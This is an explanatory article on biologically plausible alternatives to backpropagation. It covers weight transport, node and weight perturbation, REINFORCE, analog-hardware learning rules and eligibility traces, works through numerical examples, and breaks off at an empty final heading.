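# Biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation: node perturbation and credit assignment in neural circuits

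## Why is backpropagation hard to find in a brain?

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks. It computes how much each connection contributed to an error, so that small changes to all the connections together can reduce the error. Brains also learn by changing the connections between cells, and since the 1980s researchers have asked whether they could use backpropagation to do it. For about thirty years the accepted answer was that the algorithm is too complicated for a brain. In *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, Whittington and Bogacz (2019) call this view a dogma and believe recent models have overturned it. The alternatives to backpropagation range from rules that add random noise to neural activity and keep the changes that helped, to circuits that deliver a separate error signal to every cell.

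### Neurons and networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and combines them in its cell body. When the combined signal reaches a threshold, the cell sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down an outgoing fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where an arriving spike releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell. Experience changes these strengths, and most neuroscientists think this change is the main physical basis of learning.

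Artificial networks keep little of this. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes the usual simplification, the point neuron, which has no dendrites. A point neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One can read the result as a firing rate and the weight as the strength of a synapse, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The neurons are usually arranged in an input layer that holds the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that gives the answer.

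Training uses a measure of error called the loss, a single number that grows as the output moves away from the desired output, or target. Each weight has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases slightly. The list of slopes for all the weights is the gradient. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a small step against its slope.

The slope is easy to find for a weight near the output but hard to find for one several layers down, because the task specifies what the output should be but not what any hidden neuron should do. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each neuron or synapse contributed to the result, and so how it should change. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to deciding which moves won or lost a game of chess. Whittington and Bogacz give the example of a child who misnames a letter, where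 the fault may lie in synapses in speech areas, visual areas, the associative areas between them, or some combination. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues observe in *Backpropagation and the brain* that the cortex also has many layers, which makes it hard to determine how a change at any one synapse affects behaviour.

### Backpropagation with small numbers

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The inputs are 1 and 2. Neuron A has input weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Neuron B has input weights 1 and 0.5, so its output is 2. The output neuron weights A by 2 and B by −0.5, so its output is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target,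 the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

That is the forward pass. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the backward pass, which starts from the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, here −2, so a higher output would mean a lower loss. Neuron A affects the loss only through the output, and each extra unit of A adds 2 units to the output, so the slope for A is −2 × 2 = −4. For B it is −2 × −0.5 = +1. A should therefore have been more active and B less.

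The slope for a weight is the activity of the sending neuron times the slope at the receiving neuron. In the table, we calculate this slope for all six weights and then subtract one hundredth of each slope from its weight.

| Connection | Sender's activity | Slope at receiver | Slope for weight | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 1 | −4 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Input 2 to A | 2 | −4 | −8 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
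| Input 1 to B | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Input 2 to B | 2 | +1 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| A to output | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2.02 |
| B to output | 2 | −2 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.46 |

With the new weights, the same inputs give an output of about 1.53, and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.08. Engineers use backpropagation because one backward pass finds the slope of the loss for every weight, with roughly as much computation as another forward pass.

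The weights 2 and −0.5 each did two jobs. They carried activity from the hidden neurons to the output, and then they carried the error from the output to the hidden neurons. In a larger network the error at a layer is

e = f′(u) · Wᵀe↑

Here e↑ holds the errors of the layer above, and W is the table of forward weights into that layer. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so it carries errors from receivers back to senders. The factor f′(u) is the slope of each neuron's function, which was 1 for both A and B. If the return path to A had a weight of −2 instead of 2, the slope for A would be +4, and the weights into A would all move the wrong way.

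### The objections

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in the same paper that their procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, compared backpropagation with several other models of learning, including his own. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, a review of the new algorithms in *Nature*, Francis Crick (1989) found most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, trace the standard complaints to these two critics. They credit Grossberg with the term "weight transport" and Crick with the early remark that the algorithm is nonlocal. It is nonlocal in space, because the change at one synapse depends on the strengths of others, and in time, because errors become available only after activity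 has passed through the whole network.

Weight transport is the requirement that the feedback path use the same weights as the forward path. Neuroscientists presume that signals cross a synapse in only one direction, according to *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience*. The error in the example therefore cannot return through the synapse that carried A's activity upward. It needs a separate path with synapses of strength 2 and −0.5, which must change to 2.02 and −0.46 after one step of learning. Von Hünerbein and colleagues write that biologists know of no mechanism that copies a strength from one synapse to another. The return path is also sometimes missing. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions much more often than chance would produce, but not always.

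The signs of the weights add another difficulty. Cortical neurons either excite their targets or inhibit them, a rule known as Dale's law. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, write it as the condition that all of a neuron's outgoing weights share a sign. The forward half of the example meets this condition, since A only excites and B only inhibits, but the backward half does not, because a single cell carrying the output error would have to excite A and inhibit B. An extra inhibitory cell on the way to B would fix this but add another connection strength to match.

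How serious the weight transport problem is depends on how closely the feedback weights must match the forward weights. Whittington and Bogacz report that networks that send errors back through random connections (feedback alignment is the best-known version) perform well on classification tasks, though they add that some concern remains. Weight transport therefore rules out the textbook algorithm but not its close variants. People who design learning rules still have to work around the problem. *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (2026) starts from an exact feedback term for each neuron, which depends on the neuron's outgoing weights and on the readout weights of its targets. The local version replaces these weights with a single random weight per neuron, its sign and a fixed gain.

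A less famous objection concerns how a brain would represent the errors. In the example, A's output stays at 1 while the algorithm computes its slope of −4, so the error never disturbs the activity. Whittington and Bogacz point out that ordinary artificial networks manage this because a separate program computes the errors, and the neurons hold only activity. A brain has no such program, so its errors would have to travel as neural signals, which normally alter the firing of the cells that receive them. The errors would also need a sign, but firing rates cannot fall below zero. A cell that carries both −4 and +1 would have to use some resting rate as its zero point, or the brain would need separate groups of cells for positive and negative errors. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) includes unsigned errors among its five criteria for a plausible rule.

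This objection is arguably more serious than its reputation suggests, because it affects what experimenters should find in living tissue. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite an analysis of cortical recordings which suggests that targets strongly influence firing during learning. If so, the cortex does not separate error from activity as backpropagation does. They propose that a neuron can hold its error in one dendritic compartment and its prediction in another, and they think dendrites are necessary for powerful local learning. This arrangement would answer the objection in principle, but most theories of this kind still lack experimental confirmation, as *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* cautions.

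Backpropagation also alternates between two phases, and the backward phase uses numbers from the forward one. The change to the weight from input 2 to A is proportional to −4 × 2, so the 2 must still be available when the −4 arrives. But people go on seeing and acting while they learn, so the eye may have moved to something else by then. Some models use two phases that are both biologically plausible. The network first predicts, then settles again with the target present. Each synapse weakens in proportion to the joint activity of the neurons it connects in the first phase, and strengthens in proportion to it in the second. These models need a signal that switches every synapse between weakening and strengthening. Whittington and Bogacz think it is unclear whether the brain has such a signal, although rhythms such as the theta oscillation of the hippocampus might serve as one.

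The phases and the stored activities don't seem to rule out backpropagation in a brain. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists both as problems and addresses them with a simulated circuit that learns continuously. A synapse might also keep a fading record of its recent activity, called an eligibility trace, until the error arrives, which is a modest requirement if the error takes only a fraction of a second.

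The memory that backpropagation requires is no longer modest when the task is a sequence. Speech and movement call for recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back onto one another and activity at one moment depends on earlier activity. Rumelhart and colleagues showed how to train these networks by treating each time step as another layer. A recurrent network that runs for three steps becomes a layered network with three sets of connections, all with the same weights, and the errors pass down through the layers and so backward in time. The method requires a stored history of every neuron's output, and it averages the slopes computed for each weight at the different steps. To learn a ten-second melody this way, a brain would have to go through ten seconds of its own activity in reverse while passing the errors back.

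Hardly anyone defends backpropagation through time as biologically realistic. *Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback* describes the standard rules for recurrent networks as nonlocal and acausal, which is the strongest objection to the literal algorithm. A simulated network can still learn across delays without it. *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* uses a task from rodent experiments, in which the animal runs along a virtual track, passes visual cues on its left and right, and later has to turn towards the side that had more of them. The order of the cues doesn't matter, so the animal has to count them. A simulated network of spiking neurons learned the task with a rule called e-prop, which carries eligibility traces forward in time instead of running backward. Von Hünerbein and colleagues doubt that real synapses can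 store such complex traces, and they add that the approach does not work when signals take time to travel between neurons, as they do in a brain.

Another difficulty is that neurons send spikes, while backpropagation needs a smooth function with a slope. Whittington and Bogacz count this among the three main difficulties, but researchers have since extended the algorithm to spiking neurons, and it now seems the least serious of the three.

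### What makes a rule local

A learning rule is local if the change at a synapse depends only on signals available at that synapse. Montanari and colleagues use a narrow definition that allows only variables of the sending and receiving neurons. Any theory of learning from reward needs a wider definition that also allows chemicals, such as dopamine, that the brain broadcasts to many synapses at once.

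The classic local rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active together. In its simplest mathematical form, the change is proportional to the product of the two activities. For the synapse from input 2 to A, that product is 2 × 1 = 2, whether the target is 3, 1 or −50. Hebb's rule can pick out regularities in the input, but on its own it does not take into account whether the network succeeded or failed.

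Backpropagation changes the same synapse in proportion to 2 × −4. The 2 is the sender's activity, which is available at the synapse, and multiplying two numbers is no harder here than in Hebb's rule. But the synapse has no access to the −4, which depends on the error at the output and on the weight between A and the output. If some circuit delivered −4 to neuron A, the remaining step would be local. Judging whether a rule is local therefore requires knowing how each term in its formula gets to the synapse, and with backpropagation the whole difficulty is delivering the error.

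### Scalar and vector feedback

Proposals for how a brain might deliver it fall into two families. With scalar feedback, every neuron receives the same number, such as a reward or the loss. With vector feedback, each neuron receives its own teaching signal. In the example, scalar feedback would send the loss of 2 to both A and B, while vector feedback would send something like −4 to A and +1 to B.

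Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread widely through the brain and influence plasticity, are an obvious biological carrier for scalar feedback. A learning rule that multiplies such a signal by input activity and output activity is called a three-factor rule. Von Hünerbein and colleagues list simulated networks that have learned patterns, speech and the separation of mixed images with the help of a global third factor, but they also point out that neuromodulators act slowly and with little spatial precision. A deeper problem is that if neuron A should become more active and neuron B less, a single number sent to both doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them. The rule must get the difference from something specific to each neuron. Node perturbation, for instance, uses random noise in the neuron's own activity and compares that noise with the change in the loss.

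This is slow, and Whittington and Bogacz say that learning from a global error signal does not scale with the size of the network. Vector feedback avoids the problem by giving each neuron its own direction, but something has to produce those separate signals, which raises the objections about return paths and signed errors again. Roughly, vector feedback is easier to learn from than a global signal but harder to deliver. Feedback can be broadcast and still be vector feedback, as long as the signal that finally acts on each neuron is different. For example, *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* broadcasts the output error to all neurons, but it counts as vector feedback because each neuron weights the error by its own random number.

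Either kind may follow the gradient without being backpropagation. The gradient is a list of slopes, and backpropagation is one procedure for computing it. An approximate gradient is often enough, because a small enough step lowers the loss whenever it points more downhill than uphill. The same paper shows that even if a rule gets the size of each neuron's feedback wrong, its feedback overlaps positively with the exact feedback as long as more than half the signs are correct, with each neuron weighted by its influence. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested looking for more biologically plausible ways of doing gradient descent in 1986.

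We can estimate the slope for neuron A without sending an error backward through any weight. If we raise A's output by 0.1, from 1 to 1.1, and change nothing else, the network's output rises from 1 to 1.2 and the loss falls from 2 to 1.62. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in A's output gives −3.8, close to the exact slope of −4.

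## How does node perturbation turn one number into a gradient?

The test that gave neuron A's slope works for any neuron, so one could repeat it for every neuron in the network. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes a training rule that does this, but a network of a million neurons would need a million and one runs to learn from a single example. Node perturbation tests all the neurons in the same run by adding a different random amount to each one, then averages over many runs to separate their effects.

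### The procedure

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, write the rule for one layer of neurons. A list x holds the activities of the inputs, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get its summed input. One update takes five steps:

1. Run the network on x and measure the loss, E.
2. Draw a random number for each neuron from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The list of these numbers is the noise, ξ.
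3. Run the network on x again, this time adding each neuron's number to its summed input, and measure the new loss, E′.
4. Send the difference E′ − E to every neuron.
5. Change the weights by ΔW = −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)ξxᵀ.

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and ξxᵀ is a table with one entry for each synapse. For the synapse from input k to neuron i, the formula reads

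ΔWᵢₖ = −(η/σ²) · (E′ − E) · ξᵢ · xₖ

This is a three-factor rule in which the neuron's noise takes the place of its output activity. If the noise lowered the loss, E′ − E is negative, and the weights change so that the same input will later push the neuron in the direction of the noise. If the noise raised the loss, the weights change the opposite way. Dividing by σ² removes the effect of the noise's size. Doubling the noise roughly doubles the change in the loss, so (E′ − E)ξ becomes roughly four times as large, and σ² also quadruples.

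### Four noisy estimates

Suppose a network has two linear output neurons. Output 1 is 3 above its target and output 2 is 1 below, so the errors are (3, −1). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, ½ × (9 + 1) = 5. The derivative of this loss with respect to each output equals that output's error, so the gradient is also (3, −1).

Each output receives noise of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, which makes σ² = 0.01. If both receive +0.1, the errors become (3.1, −0.9) and the loss rises by 0.21 to 5.21. Multiplying 0.21 by the noise of 0.1 and dividing by 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 2.1 for both outputs. The table lists all four noise combinations. The last column shows the loss after one update, for a layer with input activities of 1 and 2 and a learning rate of 0.01.

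| Noise | New errors | E′ | E′ − E | Estimated gradient | Loss after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | (3.1, −0.9) | 5.21 | +0.21 | (2.1, 2.1) | 4.80 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | (3.1, −1.1) | 5.41 | +0.41 | (4.1, −4.1) | 4.22 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | (2.9, −1.1) | 4.81 | −0.19 | (1.9, 1.9) | 4.82 |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | (2.9, −0.9) | 4.61 | −0.39 | (3.9, −3.9) | 4.26 |

Each of these estimates is poor. Two of the four have the wrong sign for output 2, so following them would lower an output that is already too low. But the four first numbers average 12/4 = 3 and the four second numbers average −4/4 = −1, so the average estimate is exactly the gradient.

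The individual estimates are poor because both neurons receive the same change in the loss, which combines the effects of both. Noise in output 1 changes the loss by about 0.3, and noise in output 2 changes it by about 0.1. The estimate for output 1 is its true slope of 3, plus or minus 1. The estimate for output 2 is its true slope of −1, plus or minus 3, so the interference from output 1 is three times as large as the slope itself. The remaining 0.1 in each estimate comes from the curvature of the loss.

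All four updates nevertheless lower the loss. An update with the exact gradient would lower it from 5 to 4.51. Two of the noisy updates lower it further, but only because their gradient estimates are too large, which makes the steps bigger.

### Why the average is the gradient

Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the summed input of neuron i. If the noise is small, its effects on the loss simply add up:

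E′ − E ≈ g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + gₙξₙ

This is a first-order expansion, which treats the loss as a flat slope over the small region that the noise explores. The rule multiplies the difference by the neuron's own noise and divides by the variance:

(E′ − E)ξᵢ/σ² ≈ gᵢ · ξᵢ²/σ² + (the sum of gⱼ · ξⱼξᵢ/σ² over all other neurons j)

The noise has mean zero, so the average of ξᵢ² is its variance, σ², and the first term averages to gᵢ. The noise in neuron j is independent of the noise in neuron i, so their product averages to zero. The interference from other neurons therefore averages to zero as well, leaving only gᵢ.

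Finally, the slope for each neuron gives the slopes for its incoming weights. As in backpropagation, the slope for a weight is the receiver's slope times the sender's activity, gᵢxₖ. The average update is therefore −η · gᵢ · xₖ, the same update as gradient descent. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for small noise in any set of adjustable quantities. It also shows that the scatter around the true gradient shrinks towards zero as one averages over more noise samples.

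The expansion also explains why all four updates in the table lowered the loss. An update moves the summed inputs in the direction of the noise if the noise lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if the noise raised it. To first order, this changes the loss by −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)² times the sum of the squared input activities, which is never positive. In *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization*, Cauwenberghs proved the equivalent result for noise in the weights. If the noise and the steps are small enough, the network can update its weights after every sample instead of averaging first, and the averaging happens over the course of learning.

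The proof assumes that each output's noise is independent. If both outputs in the example always received the same noise, only the estimates (2.1, 2.1) and (1.9, 1.9) would occur. Their average is (2, 2), so both outputs would fall together until the errors reached (2, −2). At that point, lowering both would reduce one output's loss as much as it raised the other's, so learning would stop with the total loss at 4. Partly shared noise is less harmful. Cauwenberghs notes that learning can still converge as long as the noise varies in every direction, but learning no longer follows the steepest path and takes longer.

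The average in the example was exact even though the noise was not especially small. For a linear network with a squared loss, the expansion leaves out only a curvature term, which is the same for any noise ξ and its opposite −ξ. The rule multiplies this term by the noise, so the contributions from ξ and −ξ cancel in the average. With other networks and losses, the average is slightly off, but the error shrinks as the noise gets smaller.

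### Noise in the weights

Weight perturbation uses the same idea but adds the noise to the weights. It draws a table ψ with one random number for each weight, runs the network with and without it, and changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)ψ

The same proof works for weight perturbation, with weights in place of summed inputs. It is one step shorter because the noise is added directly to the weights being updated. The formula no longer includes the input activity x, so, as Oripov and colleagues point out, a synapse can compute its update from only its own noise and the broadcast result. Node perturbation also needs the sender's activity, but both rules are local.

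But weight perturbation is noisier. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so weight perturbation adds a million random numbers where node perturbation adds a thousand. Each weight's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others, which generally makes weight perturbation slower. In convolutional layers, weight perturbation can add fewer random numbers than node perturbation, because these layers apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. One network that Oripov and colleagues trained has 480 weights and 37,632 neurons in its first layer, but about 1,015,000 weights and 132,000 neurons overall.

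### Hidden layers

Credit assignment was easy in the single-layer example because each output had its own target. The small network from the previous section is a better test. Its weights to the output neuron were 2 from A and −0.5 from B, and the exact slopes were −4 for A, +1 for B and −2 for the output neuron.

Suppose A and B each receive noise of +0.1 and the output neuron receives −0.1. A's noise raises the output by 0.2, B's lowers it by 0.05, and the output neuron's own noise lowers it by 0.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.05 and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.90. The estimates are −0.99 for A, −0.99 for B and +0.99 for the output neuron, and the last two have the wrong sign. Over all eight possible combinations of noise signs, the estimates average exactly −4, +1 and −2.

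Node perturbation finds these slopes without sending errors backward. A's noise travels forward through the weight of 2, so it has twice the effect on the output. The noise's effect on the loss therefore already reflects the forward weights, and the network doesn't need a second copy of them.

In a deeper network, noise from early layers reaches all the later ones. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2026) point out in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* that a later layer's total change therefore includes inherited noise as well as its own, and that the rule needs the layer's own noise separately. In the small network, the output neuron's summed input changed by +0.05, but its own noise was −0.1. If the rule used the total change, the average estimate for the output neuron would be −10.5 instead of −2. In a layer of several neurons, the inherited noise is also partly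 shared between them, which can turn the average estimate away from the steepest direction. Dalm and colleagues have a variant of the rule that uses total changes and corrects for their size.

Dalm and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only for a version that perturbs one layer at a time, and they describe the usual version as biased. But the first-order argument covers noise in all the layers at once, because the expansion doesn't depend on which layer a neuron is in. Any bias must therefore come from the higher-order terms, which vanish as the noise shrinks. In their experiments, the noise variance was only one millionth.

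### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams arrived at the same rule by studying reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without being told the right answer. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considers networks whose neurons produce random outputs, with probabilities that depend on their weights and inputs. After each trial every neuron receives the same reward r, and each weight w changes by

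Δw = α(r − b) · ∂ln p/∂w

Here α is a learning rate, b is a baseline that doesn't depend on the neuron's current output, and p is the probability of the output that the neuron produced. The last factor gives the change in the weight that would make this output more likely. The rule therefore makes an output more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Williams named this family of rules REINFORCE, an acronym that names the three factors in the formula.

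The proof that REINFORCE follows the gradient doesn't need a Taylor expansion. The average reward is the sum of r × p over all possible outputs, so its slope is the sum of r × ∂p/∂w. Because ∂p/∂w equals p × ∂ln p/∂w, this sum is the average of r × ∂ln p/∂w, which the rule estimates one trial at a time. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always sum to one, so their slopes sum to zero, and they still sum to zero when multiplied by b.

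Now suppose a neuron's output y is its summed input plus Gaussian noise ξ, which follows a bell curve with variance σ². The logarithm of its probability is −ξ²/2σ² plus a constant, where ξ is y minus the summed input. Its slope with respect to the weight from input k is ξxₖ/σ². If the reward is the negative of the noisy loss, −E′, and the baseline is −E, Williams's formula becomes

Δw = −(α/σ²)(E′ − E)ξxₖ

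This is node perturbation. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, also note that REINFORCE and node perturbation coincide for Gaussian noise. In a network with several layers, the two still differ slightly because REINFORCE uses the input the neuron received in the noisy run, while node perturbation usually uses the input from the clean run. This difference also vanishes as the noise shrinks.

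REINFORCE gives a more general guarantee than the first-order proof. It holds for noise of any size, but the guarantee is for the average performance of the noisy network, and the noiseless network may have a slightly different optimum. It also applies to neurons that either fire or stay silent. If a standard S-shaped function of the summed input gives the neuron's firing probability p, the noise term is y − p, where y is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it did not. When a neuron fires despite a low p, its noise term is large and positive, and its active inputs get most of the credit or blame.

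Neither proof guarantees that learning reaches the right solution. Williams gives the example of a single unit that chooses between two actions. On average, each update moves it towards the better action, but there is always some chance that it settles permanently on the worse one.

The baseline matters much more in practice than in the proof. Without it, the first estimate in the table would be 5.21 × 0.1/0.01 = 52.1 for both outputs, and the four estimates would be (52.1, 52.1), (54.1, −54.1), (−48.1, −48.1) and (−46.1, 46.1). They still average (3, −1), but each is more than ten times too large, and updates based on the last two would go uphill. Williams's theory does not determine which baseline is best, but he found in simulations that one based on recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

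### Origins in adaptive hardware

Much of the early work on perturbation came from engineers who wanted to build neural networks as analog circuits, where voltages or currents represent activities and weights. Backpropagation was hard to build this way because it needed synapses that carry signals in both directions, the hardware version of weight transport, and extra circuitry to compute the slope of each neuron's activation function. Manufacturing flaws also kept real chips from exactly matching the equations.

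Widrow and Lehr describe Madaline Rule III, which David Andes of the US Naval Weapons Center at China Lake invented in 1988. "Madaline" was the Stanford group's name for a network of many adaptive linear elements, or Adalines. The rule perturbs the summed input of one element at a time. Widrow and his students were the first to recognise that it is mathematically equivalent to backpropagation when the perturbation is small. Widrow and Lehr still recommended backpropagation for digital computers, but they preferred Madaline Rule III for analog hardware, and a company had already built a chip based mainly on it.

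Jabri and Flower (1992), in *Weight Perturbation*, described Madaline Rule III as "node perturbation" and proposed perturbing the weights instead, one at a time. They argued that perturbing neurons requires extra connections to deliver the perturbation to each neuron and read out its activity, while a chip already has wires for setting the weights. In simulation, they trained a network with 21 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs to classify electrical recordings from inside the heart. After learning from 120 examples, it classified 91% of 2,600 test recordings correctly, the same accuracy as with backpropagation. They also built a small circuit that, despite considerable electrical noise, learned the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

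Changing one weight at a time wastes the main advantage of a parallel circuit. In *Model-free distributed learning*, Dembo and Kailath (1990) had already proposed varying all the weights continuously and correlating each variation with the measured performance. The method does not depend on the details of the network, so it tolerates differences between supposedly identical circuits. But it correlates the variations with the whole error, without subtracting anything from it, so it has the same problem as the estimates of around 50 in the example.

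Cauwenberghs's rule perturbs all the weights at once, like Dembo and Kailath's, and subtracts the error measured without noise, like Jabri and Flower's. He also suggested noise of fixed size and random sign, like the ±0.1 in the example, because it simplifies the multiplication circuits. In a simulation, the rule trained a recurrent network to trace a figure eight using only the total error over each full trace, once with noise and once without. It did not need the stored history that backpropagation through time requires. Several other groups independently derived much the same algorithm.

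Maeda, Hirano and Kanata (1995), in *A Learning Rule of Neural Networks via Simultaneous Perturbation*, measured the loss with the noise added and then with the same noise subtracted. In the example, this would replace the estimates (2.1, 2.1) and (1.9, 1.9) with (2, 2), which removes the error from curvature but not the interference between outputs. Their rule needs two forward runs per update, however large the network. They built an analog circuit that used the rule, and in simulation they trained a network of over 1,500 weights to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. Training was much less reliable on this larger task, with only 36% of 50 attempts succeeding within the time limit.

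Modern node perturbation adds noise to the neurons' summed inputs, as Madaline Rule III did, but perturbs all the neurons at once. Flower and Jabri, in *Summed Weight Neuron Perturbation*, tried a compromise: they randomly changed all the weights into one neuron at the same time, which amounts to adding noise to that neuron. Interest in such methods later faded because they seemed too slow for large networks. Oripov and colleagues have returned to them because digital machine learning uses so much energy and analog hardware might use far less.

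### What the rule needs from a circuit

The rule needs no feedback weights, because the only signal that returns from the output is one number, the same for every neuron. This avoids both weight transport and the conflict with Dale's law. A neuron also doesn't need the slope of its activation function if the noise enters before that function, because the slope is then already part of the noise's effect on the loss. Lansdell and colleagues add their noise after the function, so they have to multiply by its slope. The rule doesn't need a target for the output either, since it can use any measure of success.

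Node perturbation requires each synapse to have access to its neuron's noise as a separate signal. This is easy in a computer program, which generates the noise itself, but harder in a cell, whose activity mixes the noise with everything else that drives it, including noise from other cells. The noise must also be largely independent across neurons.

The broadcast result must have a sign to show whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. This requires a baseline, which a chip can get by processing the same input a second time without noise. An animal cannot repeat the same moment with its neural noise switched off, so it would have to estimate the baseline from earlier attempts.

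The result must also reach the synapse while x and ξ are still available. An animal may not learn whether a movement succeeded until seconds later, so its synapses would need to keep an eligibility trace of the product ξx.

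## How could synapses use a delayed reward?

The simplest baseline that an animal could build from earlier attempts is a running average of its rewards. After each trial, the average moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

R̄ (new) = a · R̄ (old) + (1 − a) · R

Here R is the latest reward, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes. The difference R − R̄ replaces the comparison between a noisy run and a clean one. Its sign is opposite to that of E′ − E, because a good outcome means a high reward but a low loss.

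### The cost of a noisy baseline

In the earlier example with two outputs, the loss was 5 without noise. If the weights don't change, a running average of the noisy losses settles near 5.01. Subtracting 5.01 instead of 5 gives the estimates (2, 2), (4, −4), (2, 2) and (4, −4), which still average to the exact gradient, (3, −1). These estimates vary slightly less than those that use the noiseless loss, because the running average already includes the small loss that noise adds on average.

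A real baseline would be less accurate than this. Hara, Katahira and Okada (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Node-perturbation Learning with Noisy Baseline*, calculated how much this slows learning in a layer of M linear outputs. They analysed a rule by Cho and colleagues that replaces the clean run with a second noisy run, with noise independent of the first. When both runs have the same amount of noise, the learning rate that reduces the error fastest falls from 1/(M + 2) to 1/(2M + 2). For 8 outputs, it falls from 1/10 to 1/18. A large network takes about twice as long to learn.

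The noisy baseline does better at the end of learning. Once the outputs are correct, any noise raises the loss, so every trial scores worse than a clean baseline. The rule then pushes the weights away from whatever noise was drawn, and the network keeps jittering around the solution. With a noisy baseline, noise raises the loss of both runs by the same amount on average, which removes much of the jitter. For very small learning rates, the formulas of Hara and colleagues imply that the leftover error with M outputs is smaller by a factor of (M + 4)/4, which is 3 for 8 outputs and 26 for 100.

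A running average of noisy trials should share this advantage, and it fluctuates less than a single noisy run. But it goes out of date as the network improves, and it can be badly wrong if some trials are easier than others.

### From spike to reward

To bridge the delay before a reward, theorists use eligibility traces, an idea that Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, follow back to at least the 1960s. Two equations describe a synapse with a trace e and a strength w:

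de/dt = −e/τ + H

dw/dt = η · M · e

H depends on the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and in the simplest case it is the product of the two activities. Without new activity, the trace e fades to 37% of its value in the time τ. M is the third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, and the synapse's strength changes only while both M and e are nonzero.

*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) shows that several families of rules differ mainly in M. M can be the reward itself, the reward minus its average (R − R̄), or a measure of surprise. A constant M gives ordinary Hebbian learning. Node perturbation fits the same form if M is R − R̄ and H is the neuron's noise times the input activity.

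The table follows one synapse with a τ of 1 second and a learning rate of 1.

| Time | Event | Trace | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | An input spike arrives and the receiving neuron fires just afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | The animal is still moving | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1 s | A reward beats expectations, and a brief dopamine pulse adds up to M = 0.5 | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| 4 s | A second, equal pulse arrives | 0.02 | +0.01 |

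The dopamine may reach millions of other synapses at the same moment, but those without a trace do not change.

A trace that lasts too long can credit failed actions along with the successful one. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle and gets it on the third attempt. Suppose the attempts are a second apart and the milk comes a second after the last one. If τ is 1 second, the three traces have faded to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37 by then, so the successful attempt gets most of the credit. If τ is 10 seconds, the traces are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.90, and the two failures get almost as much credit as the success. Theorists therefore predicted that traces for learning simple actions would last about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

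### How long real traces last

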